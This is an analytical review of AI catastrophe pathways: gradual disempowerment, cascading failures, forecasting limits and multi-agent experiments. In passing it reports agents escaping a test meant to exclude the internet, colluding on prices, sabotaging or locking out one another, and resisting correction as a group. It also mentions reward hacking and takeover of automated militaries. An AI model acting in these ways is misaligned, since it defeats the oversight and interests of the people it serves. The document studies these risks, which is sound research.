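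Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence after their labour stops being needed. It is weaker evidence about a fully automated state, because today the officials and soldiers who would have to carry out an attack on pensioners' rights are human, often with elderly parents. Duvenaud also worries that if everyone lived on state payments, every group would have to campaign constantly for a larger share, and governments would come to see active citizens as a source of instability.

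### Loyal advisers

AI could also strengthen people's influence. A loyal AI adviser could explain a complicated law, warn a voter that a policy would weaken their rights, or help rival governments reach an agreement. Davidson thinks that leaders who deal with one another repeatedly and have truthful AI to help them would have a good chance of cooperating. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

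Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, but sees two ways they could fail. People can foresee a disaster and still be unable to coordinate to prevent it, as with some wars. Governments might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and forbid the public versions from helping anyone organise an effective protest. Sharma and colleagues' findings on user ratings suggest that people may not choose the most truthful adviser either. Companies that train their systems on users' approval could sell flattery to people who think they are getting advice.

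### Past automation

Earlier machines took over many tasks without making people unnecessary. Economists warn against assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Even if AI were better than people at everything, both sides could in principle gain if people did the work where their disadvantage was smallest.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that past machines replaced tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the thinking around them. AI may be able to do that thinking too. Duvenaud adds that employing someone has costs besides their wage. If an hour of a person's work were worth £5 to an automated company, but checking it and waiting for it cost £6, the company would turn the person away even if they worked for nothing. Wages could also rise for years while people did the tasks that AI still couldn't, then collapse as the last of those tasks were automated. A healthy labour market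 in 2026 is therefore compatible with both views, though it isn't evidence for the more pessimistic one.

### Resistance, and the time to resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios move towards disaster without resisting. He criticises the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes accumulating harms, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change how a technology develops. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology itself arrives.

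The possibility that people will resist is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. But resistance might not preserve stability, because the conflict that saved a society from disempowerment could also severely damage it. Resistance also works best while institutions still need the people who are resisting. A general strike, for example, can stop an economy only while it still depends on workers.

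Davidson thinks most work on the problem can wait, since a slow change would give people time to understand it and they would have AI to help them respond. Christiano was less confident about waiting. In December 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that if people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the system would be strong enough to stop them from reversing course.

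The time available may also end abruptly. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a mix of gradual and sudden loss, in which people's hold on government weakens until much of the military is automated, and then a small group or an AI system quickly takes power. Someone planning a coup now has to persuade many soldiers to go along with it, but might need only the right administrator's password if the army were automated.

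## Accumulating shocks and chain failures

Even if no person or AI system took power, many failures, each manageable by itself, could together use up a society's money, trust and spare equipment faster than it could replace them. An ordinary shock, such as a power cut or a bank failure, could then start a collapse.

Whether a country recovers from repeated failures depends partly on how often they come. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of spare capacity, that each failure uses up 10, and that the country can rebuild up to 5 a year. If a failure comes every two years, the country recovers fully before the next one. If one comes every year, it loses a net 5 units a year and has only 40 left after twelve years, even though the failures never get worse. AI could push a country from recovery into decline by making failures more frequent or repairs slower.

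### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single AI system disrupts nearly everything society depends on, and each advantage it gains makes the next easier to gain. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause problems in separate parts of the economy, politics or the military, and these problems make one another worse. Institutions stop working in an accumulative catastrophe, whereas under gradual disempowerment they might work very well but serve someone other than the people who have lost power.

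Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an invented "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and those who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

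The scenario is less persuasive than the general idea. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. Much of the harm also comes from people misusing AI, although misaligned agents could carry out a similar attack without human direction.

Kasirzadeh's main contribution is to connect everyday harms from AI with existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, has said that his worries differ from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing disinformation or job losses could also reduce the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Decisive risk would call for central control over the most advanced systems, while accumulative risk would call for many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find. A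 later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), uses the same distinction to classify risks to society as a whole.

### Crises that make one another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains in more detail how one harm could worsen another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to make matters much worse, and that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

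Bales's argument starts from a world much like the present one. No government or company dominates the others, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions. People who doubt MIRI's predictions about superintelligence can therefore still take the argument seriously.

The interaction comes mainly from harms that reduce a society's ability to deal with other harms. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

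- Unemployment and inequality could leave ambitious people shut out of the elite, and they could draw on wider anger to try to overthrow it. The conflict would weaken the state.
- Dealing with one crisis uses up people and money needed for the next. At the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, British health services had little capacity to spare.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give those with the most influence less reason to act.
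- Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what was wrong, or on what to do about it.

Suppose a cyberattack and an epidemic would each cost a country £1 billion if they came in different years. If the attack disabled hospital computers while the wards were full, the two together might cost £5 billion. Adding up separate forecasts for each risk would then underestimate the damage by £3 billion.

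Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. Some interactions would reduce the harm. For instance, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevented several others. The model therefore describes a bad case and doesn't estimate its likelihood.

### Complexity, coupling and shared models

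The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because they are complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways its operators don't expect, and when the system is also tightly coupled, a fault spreads quickly with little slack to absorb it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill the class can wait until next week. A chemical plant may give its operators only minutes to understand a fault. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

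AI could make systems more tightly coupled by removing slack that looks like waste. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that using AI to improve short-term efficiency can erode the diversity and redundancy that make systems resilient. A farm that grows only its most profitable crop earns more in most years, but one disease can ruin it. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more broadly that societies have survived with contradictory values and flawed institutions partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error. They expect AGI to remove much of that margin. Their claim is theoretical, and AI could also detect errors sooner.

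When many organisations rely on the same model, they can all fail at once. Suppose ten neighbouring hospitals each use AI to decide which patients need urgent care, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. If the faults are independent, the chance of all ten failing on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If the hospitals all use the same model and share its faults, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but ten simultaneous failures leave no hospital nearby to take the patients.

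A shared model has advantages, since its developer can afford better testing and one repair can fix every copy. But a backup adds little protection if it uses the same model as the system it backs up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they share infrastructure or sources of information.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a failure that triggers further failures in connected systems. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. The first failure leads on average to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

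1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The last column of the table assumes that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events.

| R | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure triggers no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 | No limit | 37% |

Small changes in coupling can produce large changes in damage. Raising R from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the expected total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. When R reaches 1.00, the expected total has no limit.

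Accumulative risk can be expressed as a gradual rise in R. Suppose a country puts off grid repairs, sells its spare transformers and lets experienced engineers go, so that R rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A broken component that once led to 2 failures on average now leads to 100. Grid managers may not notice the danger, because more than a third of faults still cause no further failures.

At R = 1.1, about 82% of cascades would still die out by themselves, even though the average is unlimited. Real systems also have a limited number of parts, and R changes during an emergency, falling when operators isolate the damage and rising when they have too many failures to deal with.

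A fault in a widely used model can start many chains of failure at once. If the fault disables 1,000 organisations and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, the expected total is 2,000 failures. Reducing the links between organisations would prevent at most the 1,000 later failures. Preventing the first 1,000 would require the organisations to use different models, or the developer to release updates to a few of them at a time.

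### Three precedents

Advanced AI did not cause any of the following failures, but each of them shows part of the process at work, with good measurements.

On 6 May 2010, a group of mutual funds began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts on American shares. It used a program that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other automated traders reacted and volume rose, the program sold faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the contracts lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. The trouble spread to individual shares and funds, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The paper concludes that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it.

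An automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and within 23 minutes they had made up the loss. The companies behind the shares had not changed, so buyers had good reason to return once the selling slowed.

The CrowdStrike outage began on 19 July 2024 with a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking program let the update through, and it went to customers all at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage had wide effects because many critical services, including airlines and hospitals, used the same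 product.

The computers failed together because they had received the same file, not because they infected one another. The ten hospitals would fail together in much the same way with a shared model. The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, it involved restarting each machine in a safe mode and deleting the file. TechTarget (2024) reported that, six days after the outage began, CrowdStrike's chief executive said 97% of the company's Windows software was running again.

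On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists three large losses of generation in Spain within 20 seconds, totalling about 2,000 megawatts. Some generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose when they disconnected, which caused others to disconnect. Within four seconds of the third loss, the peninsula had also lost its main links to France and Morocco. Operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

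The blackout fits Perrow's account closely. Earlier that day, operators had damped unusual oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but could not help, because they were not designed for excess voltage. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told journalists there was "no single cause" and called the event a perfect storm, according to Euronews (2026).

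Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, Digital Substation reports. Engineers restarted separate sections of the grid, then joined them. According to Power Peak Digest, eight of these sections were running in Spain by 15:30, and operators had restored the main Portuguese grid by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00. Gas and hydroelectric plants helped, as did power from France and Morocco, the German university FAU (2025) explains. The rest of Europe suffered no significant disturbance.

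| | Flash crash, 2010 | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Iberian blackout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.1% fall in a major futures contract | About 8.5 million computers | All of mainland Spain and Portugal |
| Time to fail | 13 minutes | 78 minutes | Under half a minute |
| Time to recover | 23 minutes | Mostly within six days | About 12 to 16 hours |
| Main problem | Automated selling and too few buyers | One faulty update sent to everyone | Rising voltage and poor means of controlling it |
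| Why recovery was quick | A pause, and sound companies behind the shares | A known fix, and undamaged machines | Plants that could restart, and neighbours with power |

In all three cases, the failure left most of the important equipment intact, and people knew what they were trying to restore. Help also came from outside the failure, whether from a trading pause, a technician or a neighbouring country. Recovery would take far longer if a cascade destroyed large transformers or also spread to neighbouring countries.

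### Errors among interacting AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how errors spread when AI agents work together. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of groups of agents with and without a deliberate error, in six arrangements that include chains, debates and votes. An agent that receives a false statement may reject it, correct it or build on it, and the arrangement determines who sees its answer.

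Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded, then combined these responses to predict how badly an error would affect the whole group. The calculation adds up successive rounds of spread, as the cascade formula does, but it allows for differences between agents and stops when the task ends. Across the tests, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The method also helped with repairs, as giving extra evidence to the agents it picked out raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, with 16% more text processed.

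This is encouraging because it suggests developers can find weak points before a group fails. But the tasks were questions with known answers, and the researchers planted the errors. The results do not show how often errors arise in ordinary work, or how they would spread between companies that cannot inspect one another's agents.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed false claims through chains of AI agents, with 250 runs each for chains of two and three, and further tests on chains of five and seven. It recorded whether later agents corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified each claim. Adding an agent can therefore lower or raise R, depending on whether the agent checks the claims it receives or simply passes them on.

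*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven popular systems. They found 14 kinds of failure, including poor division of work, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking, and concluded that improving the underlying models would not be enough to fix them all.

*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same work and using the answer they agree on. Suppose five agents are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.9% of cases. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, a majority will still be wrong in 10% of cases. The agents in the Hugging Face incident all made the same mistake about how their test was scored.

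### What would make a collapse last

Even an enormous cascade can be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that recovery depends on people, knowledge, equipment and institutions, and on the ability to bring them together. A country could have plenty of engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they were needed because communications had failed or nobody knew who was in charge.

Recovery is hardest when the systems needed for repair depend on the ones that have failed. Suppose the power fails and telephone masts have batteries that last eight hours. Engineers can telephone one another throughout a six-hour repair, but if the work needs ten hours, the telephones fail first and the repair might take days. AI could create new dependencies of this kind. For example, a grid operator might need an AI system to plan the restart when the data centre that runs it has no electricity.

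Past recoveries give good reason to doubt that even a very large shock would do permanent damage. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet kingdoms and towns survived. West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies within about 25 years of their destruction in the Second World War. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for some four centuries, but they eventually resumed.

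Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected than any past civilisation, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect shocks to spread, but a weaker one to expect them to last, because international connections also helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines. The Spanish grid likewise received help through the lines that had connected it to its neighbours.

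Connections between societies are more dangerous if they spread a collapse to all of them, because there might then be no outsiders to help survivors rebuild. The Greeks regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, and West Germany and Japan rebuilt with American aid. But survivors today would have books, tools and trained people in thousands of places, and only an extremely thorough collapse would destroy them all. Kasirzadeh does not explain why survivors could never rebuild, so the case for a long global crisis is stronger than the case for an irreversible one.

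Bales offers a better explanation of how the damage could become permanent. A society in crisis might let a small group take extreme power, or leave so many decisions to AI that people could not take them back. A misaligned system could also take over more easily, because people would be slower to recognise the danger and less able to agree on a response. In each case the loss would last because people or AI systems prevented recovery. Unlike a plague or a war, which eventually ends, an AI system might go on acting in ways that kept people weak.

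Societies can also come out of a failure stronger. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, and ENTSO-E recommended faster control of voltage. But these repairs address known faults, and a country facing a new crisis every few months might not have the time and money to make them. Keeping some power stations, hospitals and payment systems able to run without AI would cost more in ordinary years, but it would give people something to rebuild from when the other systems failed.

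## Why the consequences are hard to foresee

Repairs work best on known faults. Preparing for an unprecedented crisis means guessing what form it will take, and scholars were explaining why such guesses fail long before computers existed.

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have unexpected results. People may know too little, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they don't look beyond it, or hold values that commit them to an action whatever follows. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would gather in fewer hands. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process. More research can reduce ignorance about AI, but it doesn't stop a company from rushing to release a model before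 its rivals do. A more convincing forecast could even be harder to get right, because more people would act on it.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations where they don't, usually because the case is too unusual to group with others. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down but knows roughly how many in 100,000 will. No such records exist for civilisations that built AGI. Knight wrote that people can still express an opinion as a probability and act on it. The percentages that experts give for an AI catastrophe are opinions of this kind. Knight also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Deep uncertainty includes both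 not knowing the probabilities of the outcomes and not knowing all the possible outcomes.

### Known goals and unknown means

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a beginner at chess can predict that they will lose to the program but not how. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky had already asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for both men, so the belief can only be about the result. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving.

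Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's odds. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it is probably a strong one that the spectator missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

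These forecasts work because the spectator knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. If training has given a system an aim that nobody intended, people may be unable to predict either what it will try to achieve or how. Instrumental convergence makes such a system only a little easier to predict, because Tarsney's theorems predict power-seeking mainly in systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

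### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. A person who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

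The proof rules out only predicting every decision. A good chess player could correctly guess 38 of a program's 40 moves and still lose because of the other two. A person may also be able to predict the one decision that matters, for example that the program won't resign when it is a queen ahead. It may also be possible to find out what a system will do without working it out unaided, by running a copy in a sealed test, although a copy that recognised the test might behave differently.

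Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict such systems better than chance, and expects prediction to be hardest in unfamiliar areas. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. Engineers don't promise perfect safety for bridges either, so its impossibility is by itself a weak reason for alarm.

He also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Engineers can still prove things about a single program, and they do this for some railway and aircraft software, which they write with the proof in mind. But developers don't write the weights of a neural network, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

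Even a highly capable system is easier to predict in a narrow environment. Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible in a game so simple that people already know the best strategy. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky adds that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but can be sure it won't do anything off the board. People can therefore make a system easier to predict by limiting what it can affect, as long as the limits hold. They don't always hold, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was supposed to exclude it.

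### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A language model's average error in predicting text falls steadily as developers use more computing power to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by roughly 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

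Knight observed that a producer can foresee what a multitude of customers will want more easily than one customer can foresee their own wants. A model's average error is predictable for much the same reason, since it combines a huge number of small improvements. But a large change in one skill can barely affect that average. If a skill affects one word in 100,000, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at it while the total error fell by about 0.001 per cent.

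Many tasks succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. If a model completes each step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A modest improvement at each step takes the model from almost certain failure on the longer task to success about three times in four.

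This arithmetic is behind a dispute that began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills such as adding long numbers at which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring had created many of the jumps. A test that marks a sum as either right or wrong gives no credit for getting four digits out of five. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, progress usually looked gradual.

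Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of these cases, and developers who track partial success can predict some abilities. But people who worry that a model might break into a network need to know when it will be able to complete the whole task. To forecast that, they would need to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model will be at each.

New training methods can also cause jumps in capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released in November 2024. The best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. OpenAI had trained o3, the model that scored 25%, to reason at length before answering, so forecasts based only on making older models larger would have missed the change.

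### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in an American government competition to choose new standards, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The expected cost of breaking the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of:

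2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times

The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

The attack did no practical harm, because nobody was using HAWK yet and its larger versions remained impractical to break. Finding flaws is also the purpose of such a competition, and people had earlier broken another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack matters more as evidence of how little anyone knew about what an existing model could do. Anthropic had already launched Mythos Preview, and only a year earlier language models could not analyse the most basic ciphers.

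In a related project, Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. At first the model would not engage, writing that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas, and it eventually made the attack at least 200 times faster. Someone who had stopped at the first answer would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. The model found the main result in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

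### How forecasts have fared

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest between 2021 and 2023 to forecast AI's scores on several tests. The forecasters' central estimate for MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 13% by mid-2022, but the best model scored about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results and finds that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's own predictions and the crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus did best.

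The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions about AI and other dangers had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on MATH and two other tests.

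The newest comparison, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow.

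*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. This is a fairly small error for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Around the same time, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance in answer to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which its agents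 had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. One success doesn't prove either forecast wrong, since things with a 38% chance often happen. But if the annual chance were constant over the 15 years, the experts' 60% would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year.

Most of these errors lean the same way, and people can correct for a consistent error, so it is not uncertainty in Knight's sense. The harder problem is that predicting what AI can do does not tell us how it will affect a society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which tried to describe the following five years. The essay's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, largely held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics and culture to have a growing influence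 on how AI turns out.

### What agents do in groups

Developers usually test agents one at a time, though companies increasingly run them together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which groups failed in ways a test of one agent would have missed. In one, researchers divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts given to all four supported the wrong choice, while the facts given to only one agent supported the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups chose correctly about 85% of the time when they used the Mythos 5 model, but only 17% to 36% with the other models.

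Copies of one model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they quickly flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. In a pricing game, agents each trying to maximise their own profit began fixing prices almost immediately. They still matched one another's prices to the penny after the researchers removed their private channel.

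Harmless instructions can cause conflict if they are incompatible. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. However, Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so the more capable models were not simply more peaceful.

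Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Testers can't check every combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack, form 719,400. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. For example, each agent might accept correction while the group resists it.

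### Discoveries nobody has assessed

An AI system that obeyed every instruction could still discover something dangerous that nobody had foreseen. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines used it, and that debates about whether AI will go rogue focus on the wrong question.

The physicist Michael Nielsen observes that a deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. Nature may contain what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody has found one or shown that none exists. A superintelligence might find in a few years what people would have taken centuries to find, or never found. One developer could train its system to refuse dangerous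 requests, but others could build systems without that restriction.

Nielsen argues that training on human ratings, an alignment technique, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and that its success brought enormous investment into the race for superintelligence. He therefore suspects that many people who work on alignment at leading companies have made a terrible outcome more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

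The best reply, as Nielsen acknowledges, is that societies usually deal with a technology's dangers as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden change. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In a later postscript, he gives a sceptic's answer that people in 5000 BC would have expected ruin if they had learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power, but that law and government improved as well.

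Nobody can calculate how likely a recipe for ruin is, because there is no set of comparable discoveries from which to estimate it. Nielsen is right that obedient AI would not remove this danger, but he gives too little weight to how much trustworthy systems could help find defences. People can also recognise a danger early without AI. Some of the scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, published a joint warning and gave up the work. They had time to reconsider before anyone had made such bacteria, but faster research would leave less time.

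### When people react

Suppose forecasters announce a 20% chance of an AI disaster, and a government responds with a law that cuts it to 10%. If no disaster follows, critics may call the forecasters alarmist, although both figures could have been right at the time. Something like this happened with the millennium bug. Organisations spent years repairing their computers before 1 January 2000, little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

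Predictions can also help cause what they describe. Officials who expect a rival country to race for superintelligence may start racing first. Models learn from published text, so accounts of misbehaving agents may end up in the training data of later models. Anderson thinks this could reinforce the tendency to misbehave, though he does not expect a large effect.

AI may improve the forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people at standard questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they answer conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A government deciding whether to delay a new model needs answers to conditional questions. These answers are hard to score because nobody will see what would have happened if the government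 had chosen differently.

Some events are impossible for anyone to forecast. AI Impacts calculates that a tiny uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by 5¹², or about 244 million times, and is as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's position 125 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three bounces. AI Impacts notes that this limit applies to any intelligence, although averages may still be predictable. A superintelligence that tried to steer a whole society could therefore also be wrong about the results. Its plans might fail, or they might cause damage that neither people nor the system had expected.

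### What people can still predict

People who extended existing trends have predicted AI's abilities well. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Researchers also described several kinds of failure before they happened. In 1960, Wiener gave an early account of reward hacking when he described a war machine that would win on points but lose the country. Anderson notes that Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had.

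People easily remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. For instance, the old fear that a powerful machine would take its orders too literally has held up poorly. Even the warnings that came true did not include a date or place. They were still useful, because developers can design a test for a kind of failure without knowing when it will occur.

Yampolskiy quotes an older argument by Nielsen that people could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. However clever a system is, its computers will need energy and give off heat. These limits still allow a great deal of harm, but they give people something to monitor, since a large data centre is hard to hide.

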